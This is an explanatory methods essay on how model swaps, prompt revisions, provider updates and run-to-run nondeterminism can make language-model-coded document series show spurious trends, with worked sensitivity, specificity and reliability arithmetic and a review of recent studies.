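# Separating real change from model noise in datasets coded over time by language models

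## How language models code documents, and how the coder can change

In the social sciences, coding means giving each document in a collection, such as a set of speeches or laws, a label from a fixed list so that the documents can be counted and analyzed statistically. For most of the method's history, trained people did this by following written instructions. Researchers now give much of this work to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can label an archive quickly and cheaply.

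Researchers often use the labels to track a quantity over time, such as the share of news stories each year that mention crime. That share may change because the documents changed, or because the labelling changed while the documents stayed much the same.

### From codebook to yearly share

In an invented example, a research group each year collects 1,000 government policy documents, marks whether each one contains a binding obligation, yes or no, and reports the share of yeses.

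Coding starts with a codebook, the written definitions and rules for assigning documents to categories. A codebook might define a binding obligation as any passage that requires a named party to do something or to refrain from it. Much of a codebook covers awkward cases, such as whether "agencies should publish an inventory" is binding, or whether a duty counts if it begins only when a minister signs a later order. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, treat the codebook as the link between the research question and the prompt, and they call designing that prompt arguably the most critical step.

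The prompt is the text that the group sends to the model. It contains the task, the definitions, the permitted answers and the document. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and uses these probabilities to produce its answer. Fang and colleagues suggest thinking of the model as a greatly expanded logistic regression. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance enters the choice among likely tokens, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most probable one. An output format can restrict the answer to "yes" or "no", so the group doesn't have to extract a label from a paragraph of prose. If the model codes 300 of the 1,000 documents as yes, the coded share for that year is 30 percent.

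The *coder* is the model version, prompt, settings and provider's serving system taken together. A person who does the same job is a human coder. Suppose the share of documents coded as containing a binding obligation is 30 percent one year and 36 percent the next. The *apparent change* is six points. The *real change* is the difference in the share of documents that truly contain a binding obligation, and the *coder effect* is whatever part of the six points comes from coding the two years differently.

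The scope for a coder effect depends on how the group built the series. Suppose the group already has twenty years of documents and codes all 20,000 in a single run. In this one-pass series, the same model codes every year's documents with the same prompt. The coder may still be wrong, and it may be wrong more often about old documents than about recent ones, but it does not change partway through the series.

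In a wave-by-wave series, the group codes the documents of 2024 in January 2025 and those of 2025 a year later, each time with whatever coder it is using that January. It adds the results of each batch, or *wave*, to the numbers it has already published. Projects that have to report as they go tend to work this way. The group could instead recode the full archive each time with its newest coder. That would make it a one-pass series again, but last year's published figures would also change.

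### Three ways the labels can shift

**Run-to-run variance** is how much labels differ when the same model codes the same documents again with the same prompt and settings. For example, an assistant who loses Friday's output file and reruns the script on Monday might get 304 yeses instead of 300. The documents whose labels change tend to be near the model's dividing line, where "yes" has a probability of, say, 0.52. The share of yeses can stay the same even when labels change, as when twenty documents go from yes to no and twenty others go from no to yes.

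Fang and colleagues advise setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the random seed, but they warn that causes such as server scheduling may still produce some variation. That advice is getting harder to follow. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers using Claude, lists temperature as removed from the API version dated October 21, 2026.

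**Prompt-version drift** comes from revising the prompt or the codebook between waves. For example, a researcher might notice after the first wave that the coder counts "should" as an obligation, add a line forbidding this, and code the next wave with the new prompt. People make such revisions readily because they do improve the prompt.

Fang and colleagues had a model score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. In seven of ten conversations, it scored the goal one point higher than human experts had. In at least one conversation, the model's stated reasons for its score included that the goal was measurable and actionable, which are different qualities from being specific. After several revisions to the prompt, the model's scores matched the experts' well. If the group had coded one year's conversations with the first prompt and the next year's with the last, students' goals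 would have seemed to become less specific.

**A model swap** replaces the model that does the coding. The researchers may choose it, or the provider may retire the old model or update it without announcing the change. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) describes a study of schoolteachers in which the team switched model versions between two phases of building its coding scheme. The team argues that the swap did no harm because people made the final decision on every label the model proposed. It adds that designs in which the model's output is itself the finding lack this protection. These designs include trend lines made from uncorrected model labels.

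### Model names, snapshots and retirement

Most researchers use hosted models, which run on a company's servers. A research group's script sends documents over the internet along with the name of a model. Some names refer to a *snapshot*, a fixed, dated version such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Others refer to whatever version is newest. OpenAI's chat-latest is one of these, and the company switched it to a different model on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. An unchanged script that coded one batch on the first of every month from July to December would have used four different models. Google also has such names, including gemini-flash-latest, and emails customers two weeks before each switch.

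The consequences can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one such movable name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Asking for a snapshot removes most, but perhaps not all, of this risk. A snapshot fixes the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, but the provider can still change how its servers prepare the input, schedule the computation and filter the output. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, kept both names, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. For a group using either model to code older policy documents that are scanned pages, the coder would have changed that day. Huang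 (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, counts the serving date as part of the system being measured, along with the model version.

In one documented case, a dated snapshot apparently changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o as evaluator. The measured quantity averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and snapshot name, it was exactly zero in all eight. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. A change elsewhere in the serving system would look the same from outside, and would matter about as much for a series coded over time. The paper also says that a single case establishes no general law.

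Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but according to its own list, it announced the GPT-4o shutdown only three months ahead. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot dated September 29, 2025, on November 30, 2026. Requests to a retired model fail. A group that codes documents every January would have been able to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 snapshot for only one wave each.

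Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it "for ongoing and comparative studies". It has also committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a retired model back, but the commitment does not let anyone outside the company run one today.

Open-weight models avoid most of this, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe a "versioning problem" with closed models, in which findings can no longer be reproduced once the model is withdrawn. A downloaded model is a known version that doesn't change. Michaelov and colleagues caution that the developer can update or withdraw the public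 copy, so researchers should record the download date and keep their own copy where they can. Hardware, software versions and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) can also alter the output. Archiving a model doesn't prevent prompt-version drift, which researchers cause themselves.

### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers check a coder's accuracy by comparing its labels with *gold labels*, which are labels by careful human coders that the analysis treats as correct, though some may be wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2027), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, a chapter of a forthcoming book, point out that two trained people using one codebook have always produced different labels, and that one person returning a year later would probably label some texts differently. They cite an audit of ten widely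 used machine-learning test sets that found errors in at least 3.3 percent of the labels on average. Gold labels are still the best reference available. Fang and colleagues advise keeping them out of the prompt's examples and, if the analysis will compare periods, drawing them from every period.

Two rates, measured against gold labels, describe a yes/no coder. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the coder marks as cases, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it marks as non-cases. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example of ten items judged by two observers. The example can illustrate both rates if we treat one observer's judgments as the gold labels and the other's as the coder's.

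| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Coder | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Two of the ten documents contain an obligation, and the coder finds one of them, so its sensitivity is 1/2. The other eight contain none. The coder correctly finds no obligation in five of them, so its specificity is 5/8, but it wrongly finds one in three. The coded share is therefore 40 percent, while the true share is 20 percent.

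*Raw agreement* is the share of documents on which the two rows match, here six out of ten. That sounds tolerable until one asks how often the rows would match by luck. *Krippendorff's alpha* builds the question in:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 4 out of 10 or 0.400. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Two labels drawn at random from the twenty in the table, 14 noes and 6 yeses, differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6)/(20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, which is 0.095. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0, so this coder does barely better than chance.

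The gap between raw agreement and alpha widens when the category is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 policy documents contain an obligation, a coder that always answers "no" agrees with the gold labels on 95 percent of the documents, but its alpha is slightly below zero and its sensitivity is zero.

Alpha measures agreement between any two sets of labels, so the meaning of a high value depends on which sets are compared. If the coder in the table produced the same ten labels on every run, its agreement with itself would be perfect (alpha 1), but each run would miss one of the two real obligations and report twice the true share. Something similar happens in practice. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 three times on a task about political advertising and got F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of marked cases that are true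 ones, and its maximum is 1.) The scores were nearly identical but far below the maximum.

Fang and colleagues distinguish random error, which scatters labels in no particular direction and makes a measure less reliable, from systematic error, which pushes labels the same way each time and makes it less valid. Running the coder five times and taking the majority label can reduce random error but not systematic error, so a group that reports only how consistent its coder is across runs has not shown that the labels are right.

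### Replicability and robustness

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call a result *replicable* if the same data, code and model yield the same result, and *robust* if the same data yield similar findings under a different but reasonable model, version or prompt. (Some disciplines swap the two terms.) Because a language model's output varies from run to run, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera require a replication's estimates to fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original mean score, but do not require identical labels.

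Both checks are straightforward but tedious for the one-pass series. The group reruns the 20,000 documents with the same coder to see whether the same line appears, then repeats the test with another good model or a reworded prompt. Passing the robustness check doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that most models learned from overlapping text and can make the same mistakes, so several may give the same wrong label.

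The wave-by-wave series also depends on reproducibility, meaning that the same model gives similar findings when applied to new data. The new data are next year's documents, and by then the model is often a different one. If the provider has retired the old model, researchers cannot replicate the earlier wave or run the old model on the new documents to see what share it would have found.

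## How a change of coder becomes an apparent trend

A research group that knows its coder's sensitivity and specificity can calculate what share the coder will report for any batch of documents. Repeating the calculation for a new coder shows how much the series will jump when the coder changes, even if the documents stay the same.

### The coded share

A coder's yeses come from two groups of documents: those that contain a binding obligation, some of which it finds, and those that contain none, some of which it marks anyway. Write $p$ for the true share, $q$ for the coded share, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity. Adding the two groups gives

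$$q = p \times Se + (1-p)\times(1-Sp)$$

Epidemiologists use this formula for imperfect medical tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it the same way.

Suppose 200 of the group's 1,000 documents in one year contain an obligation. A coder with sensitivity (Se) 0.80 and specificity (Sp) 0.95 finds 160 of the 200 and wrongly marks 40 of the other 800. It reports the true share, 20 percent, even though 80 of its labels are wrong, because the 40 missed obligations equal the 40 false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect coder's errors cancel at only one true share, $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$, which for this coder is 0.05/0.25, or 20 percent. The coder overstates any smaller share and understates any larger one.

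Collecting the terms that contain $p$ turns the formula into a straight line:

$$q = (Se + Sp - 1)\times p + (1 - Sp)$$

The constant, $1-Sp$, is what the coded share would be if no document contained an obligation. The slope, $Se+Sp-1$, is how many points the coded share moves when the true share moves by one point. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls the slope by its older name, Youden's J. For the coder above, J is 0.75 and the line is $q = 0.75p + 0.05$.

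### What a fixed coder does to a real change

If the same coder, with the same error rates, codes two years, the constant drops out of the difference between them:

$$q_2 - q_1 = (Se + Sp - 1)\times(p_2 - p_1)$$

So when the true share rises from 20 to 26 percent, this coder's share rises from 20 to 24.5 percent, three quarters of the real change. A fixed coder of this kind cannot produce a trend when the true share is flat, and it cannot reverse a real trend unless it does worse than chance (a negative J). The weak coder in the earlier ten-document table had a J of only 1/8, so its share would rise by less than one point for the same six-point rise.

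In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026), Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel found similar shrinkage in real data, though there the labels defined the groups being compared. They used a simple classifier to predict the gender of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920 from their names. The classifier was right 81 percent of the time and labelled about a third of the women as men. Using its labels shrank the estimated pay gap between women and men from 0.822 to 0.713 on a logarithmic scale.

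This shrinkage makes a claim of *no* change easier to support, though researchers sometimes treat it as the safe kind of error because it makes a claim of change harder to support. If the group had decided that only a change of five points or more was worth reporting, the coder's 4.5 points would be below the threshold, although the real change was six. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI-designed drug candidates, points out that ignoring such errors can make a test meant to rule out a difference too lenient.

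### A new coder and unchanged documents

Suppose the provider retires the old model after the first wave, and the group codes the second with a new one that has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.90. The true share is still 20 percent. The new coder finds 180 of the 200 obligations and wrongly marks 80 of the other 800 documents, so it reports 260 in total. The published share rises from 20 to 26 percent entirely because the coder changed.

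The group could reasonably have considered the new coder an upgrade. It misses half as many obligations as the old one, and its J is higher, at 0.80. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 90 percent compared with 92, but a check against a hundred gold labels would probably not detect a gap that small.

Of the 60 extra yeses, 20 are obligations the old coder would have missed and 40 are additional false alarms. Specificity matters more here because four documents in five contain no obligation, so losing one point of specificity raises the coded share by 0.8 points, while gaining one point of sensitivity raises it by 0.2. The imbalance grows as the category gets rarer. If only 2 percent of documents contained an obligation, the same change of coder would take the coded share from 6.5 to 11.6 percent, and the group would report that obligations had nearly doubled.

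A standard significance test cannot show whether the documents or the coder caused the difference. It compares the six-point gap with the 1.9 points or so by which two samples of 1,000 documents typically differ by chance. The resulting z-score is about 3.2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 700 comparisons. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in software that uses one language model to monitor the quality of another system's work. When the provider updates the monitoring model, an alarm may mean that the system got worse or only that the monitor changed.

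Swapping coders can also hide a real change. If the true share had fallen from 20 to 12.5 percent between the two waves, the share measured with the new coder would have been 20 percent, and the published trend line would have been flat.

A change of test had a similar effect in medicine. After 2009, US laboratories increasingly switched from a test for the gut infection *C. difficile* that missed many cases to a more sensitive genetic test. According to *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing*, the greater sensitivity raised recorded US incidence by nearly 70 percent, and in October 2016 the infection became a target in the Medicare and Medicaid incentive programs for hospitals. The new test also detected the bacterium in people it wasn't making ill. *Diagnostic stewardship to improve patient outcomes and healthcare-associated infection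 (HAI) metrics* attributes the higher hospital rates to this overdiagnosis. It cites a study of 1,416 adult patients in which those who tested positive only on the genetic test fared about as well as patients without the infection. As in the invented swap, some of the added cases were ones the old test had missed and others were false alarms.

### When the documents and the coder both change

Usually the group has no reason to think that the true share stood still. Let it rise from 20 to 26 percent while the group also swaps coders. Each coder would give these shares for each year:

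| | Old coder | New coder |
|---|---|---|
| First year (true share 20%) | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| Second year (true share 26%) | 24.5% | 30.8% |

The group published 20.0 percent for the first year and 30.8 percent for the second, an apparent change of 10.8 points. How much of that change comes from the documents and how much from the coder depends on which is changed first. Changing the documents first attributes 4.5 points to the documents and 6.3 to the coder, while changing the coder first attributes 4.8 points to the documents and 6.0 to the coder.

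The two splits differ by 0.3 points because the size of each part depends on the value at which the other is held. The old coder shows 75 percent of a real change and the new one shows 80 percent, so a real change of six points adds 4.5 or 4.8 points to the measured change, depending on which coder is used. The effect of the swap likewise depends on how many documents contain an obligation. Both splits are correct. Economists and demographers often average over the possible orders, which here gives 4.65 points for the documents and 6.15 for the coder, but the average is a convention. The choice between the splits matters little in this example because the two coders have similar slopes. If the old coder's J had been 0.40 and the new one's 0.90, the same real change would have counted for 2.4 points in one order and 5.4 in the other.

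The real change is 6.0 points, and neither document part equals it. The coder part is also 6.0 in one of the splits, but that is a coincidence. If the old coder had coded both years, the measured change would have been 4.5 points instead of 10.8, and correcting that coder's errors would have raised it to 6.0. So a little over half of the published change was real. The group cannot work this out from its own two figures. It also needs at least one of the other cells in the table, which means running a coder on a year it did not originally code.

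All of this assumes that there is a right answer about which documents contain a binding obligation. One could instead define the variable as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, in which case the new coder has no error and simply measures something else. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review written for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) find this position consistent but hard to accept, since two researchers who used different prompts would be studying different things, and each new model would raise the question of whether to revisit every earlier finding. The position is even harder to accept for a series coded wave by wave, because the variable would cease to exist when the provider retired the model. Dell and Rambachan would instead define the measure by written criteria. The true share is then the one that careful people would find if they applied the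 codebook to every document.

### Noise that averages out and shifts that do not

Run-to-run variance changes a yearly share much less than a change of coder does. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 documents are so close to the dividing line that each run labels each one yes or no at random, with equal probability. On average 25 of them get a yes, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 3.5 documents, which moves the yearly share by 0.35 points. The effect is small because most of the flips cancel out.

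The coin-flips can still push the level up or down. If only 10 of the 50 documents contain an obligation, a typical run gives 15 yeses too many and overstates the share by 1.5 points. Because this happens every year, the overstatement does not affect the trend as long as the number of these borderline documents stays about the same.

This depends on the flips being independent, meaning that the label one document gets tells us nothing about the label the next one gets. A new prompt or model generally breaks that condition. If the new coder leans toward yes, it leans that way on all the doubtful documents at once, and adding documents does not help:

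| Documents per year | Standard deviation from coin-flips (5% of documents) | Coder effect of the swap | z-score when the true share is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 points | 6 points | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 points | 6 points | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 points | 6 points | 10.1 |

With 100 documents a year, the group would probably attribute the six points to chance. With 10,000, it would be almost certain that something had changed but still wouldn't know what. Large collections are now common because language models make coding cheap, and a large collection makes a coder effect highly statistically significant. The usual test accounts for independent noise, because random flips are part of the spread in the labels, but not for a shift that all the documents share.

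### When a fixed coder's errors vary with the date

The one-pass series has no change of coder, because a single coder labels the whole archive. But the rule that a fixed coder only shrinks real changes holds only if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every year's documents, and they often depend on what the documents are like.

Suppose the archive contains strategy papers and guidance notes, and one document in five of each kind contains an obligation. The coder has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both. Its specificity is 0.98 on strategy papers but 0.88 on guidance notes, which contain many sentences with "should". Over twenty years, guidance notes grow from a quarter of the archive to three quarters. The share of documents coded as containing an obligation then rises from 19.6 to 23.6 percent, although neither the true share nor the coder has changed.

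A model's errors do vary with the material it codes. Fang and colleagues name certain topics, linguistic styles and demographic groups on which a model may do systematically worse. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) tested whether the characteristics of the person interviewed predicted a model's errors in coding the interview. They did for many of the 19 codes, but for only one when the coder was a smaller model trained on the researchers' own labels. The language models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the problem too. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B grade the answers that two other models gave to test questions. On mathematics, its J was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's. On biology, it was 0.18 for one and 0.53 for the other, although the grader and the subject were the same.

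Age is the document characteristic that matters most for a trend. Johansen and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 short texts in the English of successively earlier periods, then ran an emotion classifier on each version. The classifier got worse as the style got older. They also compared GPT-5.5's labels with their own on 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. Its average accuracy over six emotions was 0.94, but its average F1 score was only 0.69. They concede that they have no independent proof that their own labels are better, and they support them with a close reading of two paragraphs. The direction in which worse performance on old texts biases a series depends on the kind of error. If the coder mainly misses cases in the older documents, the series will show a rise.

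In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) asked six language models to score the temperature in the same 702 dated quotations about the weather, from −3 to +3. Most of the quotations were German, and they were written between 1500 and 2000. Compared with scores assigned by historical climatologists, all six models' errors drifted toward warmth as the quotations became more recent, by between 0.13 and 0.34 points per century. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the steepest drift. It scored the sixteenth-century quotations 0.33 points too cold on average and those from 1900 to 1949 about 1.0 point too warm. A climate series built on its labels would have shown about 1.3 points more warming between those periods than the climatologists' scores did.

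Creanga and Dinu suspect that the models' output reflects a present-day belief that the world has warmed, regardless of the text. When they removed explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini", the drift stayed about the same in all four models they retested. They acknowledge that words for weather may have changed meaning over five centuries and that older texts are harder to read. They also caution that the calendar year explains only 1 to 5 percent of the variation in the models' errors. That is minor for a single quotation, but averaging many quotations per period shrinks any independent part of the remaining error without shrinking the drift, so a small drift can dominate the long-run trend.

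The agreement among the six models would have misled anyone who used a second model to confirm a trend found by the first. Dell and Rambachan cite benchmark studies in which models get the same items wrong, and increasingly so as they become more capable. They attribute this to similar designs and tuning and to overlapping training text. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports that the models did substantially worse on older speeches and that their errors were often correlated.

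### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

Accuracy doesn't reflect the direction of errors or the year they occur. In the running example, a coder that is 95 percent accurate each year makes 50 errors a year. Suppose all 50 are missed obligations in the first year and false alarms in the last. If the true share stays at 20 percent, the coded share rises from 15 to 25 percent, even though accuracy is 95 percent in both years.

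If accuracy is $A$ in both years, the apparent change can differ from the real one by at most $2(1-A)$, which is ten points at 95 percent accuracy. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) write in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a model with 95 percent accuracy can bias an estimate arbitrarily if its errors are correlated with the variables under study. The error in a difference between two shares is limited, but a limit of ten points is still much larger than a real change of two or three. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper, proves that knowing a model's labels are everywhere within some small margin of the right ones does not guarantee a valid estimate in every application.

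Better accuracy helps when other things are equal. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) simulated classifiers with accuracies from 60 to 95 percent and found that the more accurate ones caused less bias. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a case where other things are not equal. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the chance of an adverse event, with a true effect of 1.0 in a logistic regression, and had three artificial coders look for the event.

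| Coder's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events in treated patients, 1% in the rest | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events in treated patients, 30% in the rest | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The same arithmetic applies if "treated" means "from the later period" and the effect is a change over time. The least accurate coder produced the estimate closest to the true effect. The other two differ in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, yet one shrinks the effect by almost two thirds and the other inflates it by more than two fifths.

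## Coding the same documents again with the same model and prompt

Researchers can measure run-to-run variance directly by coding the same documents again with the same model and prompt and comparing the labels. A rerun on the same afternoon reflects only causes that vary from one request to the next, while a rerun three months later also reflects anything the provider changed in the meantime. Long intervals matter more for trends because the waves of a series are usually months or years apart. Few researchers have tested long intervals, and most of those who did gave the models tasks other than coding documents.

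### Why labels differ at temperature zero

At temperatures above 0, random token sampling can change some labels between runs. At temperature 0, a document should get the same label every time, but a hosted model may still give it different labels.

The reason is rounding, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from September 2025. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,250, and adding another 23.4 gives 1,270. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and adding 1,230 to that gives 1,280.

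A model's token probabilities come from an enormous number of such sums. To save time, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up each sum. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a document's probabilities can differ slightly between a quiet hour and a busy one even when the model, prompt and settings are the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server returns exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same requests again. This rules out the cause many engineers had blamed, the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish their work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about another program for running models, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

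The lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request, to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the chip adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The fix slows the server down: in a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of its two versions, compared with 26 seconds normally.

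When a model answers "yes" or "no" immediately, it produces about one token, and a tiny rounding difference can change that token only if the two answers are almost tied. If the model reasons for several hundred tokens before answering, there are many more points where two tokens are almost tied, and a different word at any of them can lead to a different conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all change a model's responses, and that the effect is largest in reasoning models because small differences in early tokens lead to larger differences later.

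Researchers can control all of this by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, but many rent access to one instead. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosting companies. They conclude that open weights and a temperature of 0 are not enough to make the results reproducible in that setting. The hosts may run the weights differently, so two documents in one run may in effect have had different coders.

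### Intraclass correlation and F1

Studies of repeated coding often report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It is the share of all the variation in the labels that comes from differences between documents, as opposed to differences between runs on the same document:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{documents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{documents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

The ICC is 1 if each document gets the same label in every run, since $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is then zero, and 0 if the labels are unrelated to the documents.

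The coder in the invented example decides 50 of 1,000 documents by coin-flip. If it codes 30 percent of all documents as containing an obligation, the total variance of the labels, with yes as 1 and no as 0, is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Each coin-flip document has a variance of 0.25 between runs and the other 950 have none, so the average is 0.0125 per document. The ICC is 1 − 0.0125/0.21, or 0.94. If the coder marked only 5 percent of the documents, the total variance would be 0.0475 and the same 50 coin-flips would give an ICC of 0.74. The yearly share varies by the same amount between runs in both cases, so a low ICC for a rare category does not by itself mean that the trend line is noisy.

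Some versions of the ICC measure *consistency* and ignore a difference that affects every document in a run equally, such as one run scoring everything half a point higher. The group needs to detect such shifts in a series coded over time, so it should use a version that measures *absolute agreement*, which counts them.

F1 measures accuracy against gold labels. It divides twice the number of cases the coder found by that number plus the errors of both kinds:

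$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{found}}{2 \times \text{found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed}}$$

The old coder from the invented swap found 160 obligations, missed 40 and raised 40 false alarms, so its F1 is 320/400, or 0.80. The new coder found 180, missed 20 and raised 80 false alarms, so its F1 is 360/460, or 0.78. The scores are almost the same, but the old coder reported a share of 20 percent and the new one 26 percent. F1 adds missed cases and false alarms together, while missed cases lower the yearly share and false alarms raise it. For a variable with more than two categories, researchers usually compute F1 for each category and average the results.

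### Repeats within one session

In *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, Lin and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4 code 200 randomly chosen New York Times articles from a database of protest coverage. They ran the same prompt with the same settings 25 times and treated each run as a separate coder. GPT-4 coded whether each article mentioned police at the event and placed the size of the protest on a six-step scale from fewer than ten people to 10,000 or more.

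The ICC was 0.934 for police presence (95 percent confidence interval 0.921 to 0.946) and 0.518 for protest size (0.463 to 0.577). Lin and Zhang use a scale that rates values above 0.9 as excellent and values from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate. Differences between reruns accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in the police label and almost half of the variation in the size label. Lin and Zhang attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task. The six-step size scale also has five borders at which a label can flip, compared with one for the yes/no police question.

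Lin and Zhang also retrieved the probability that GPT-4 gave to its answer on police presence. It was above 95 percent for most articles and lower for 137. They suggest that people look at these 137 articles, which are the most likely to get a different code when the model codes them again.

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral, ten times each at temperature 0. These models are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent across runs, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. The two open-weight Llama models had averages close to 1. Most scores were above 0.8, the level that Krippendorff considers satisfactory.

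Timoneda and Vallejo Vera got three nearly identical F1 scores from Gemma 4, which is evidence that its accuracy was stable but doesn't establish that its labels were. In the invented example, a run with 184 of the 200 obligations correctly labeled and 76 false alarms has an F1 of 0.80, the same as the old coder, but its estimate is 26 percent where the old coder's was 20. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that the errors can fall in different places even when F1 is stable. They recommend reporting how many individual labels change between runs and repeating the final analysis on each run's labels instead of assuming that the result will be the same.

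Some researchers avoid the random draw altogether. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Licht (2026) had models rate the emotional arousal of speakers in videos on a numbered scale. Licht then averaged all the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each, rather than using the number the model wrote. Applied to yes/no coding, this method would count a document with a 0.52 probability of "yes" as 0.52 of a document, so its value could no longer flip between 0 and 1. The method needs access to the probabilities, which not every hosted model provides. It also worked less well for a model whose reasoning could not be fully switched off, because nearly all the probability was on one answer by the time that model wrote the number.

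Licht ran the open-weight models on local hardware, always taking the most probable token, and treated their scores as almost perfectly repeatable when correcting the results for measurement error. That assumption is reasonable when the machine and batch are fixed, but less safe for the Gemini models in the same study, which Licht accessed through Google's servers.

### How far flipped labels move a yearly share

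These reliability figures are easier to judge as numbers of documents. Suppose the group codes a yes/no variable twice for the same 1,000 documents, and 30 percent of the labels are yes. Two labels picked at random differ with a probability of 0.42, so a reliability of 0.934 means that the runs disagree on 0.066 × 0.42, or 2.8 percent, of the documents. If each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the two yes totals will typically differ by about the square root of the number of disagreements.

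| Reliability between runs | Example of a variable with this reliability | Documents labelled differently | Typical gap between the two yearly shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | (invented) | 4 | 0.2 points |
| 0.934 | Police presence, GPT-4 | 28 | 0.5 points |
| 0.78 | Stance on immigration, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92 | 1.0 point |
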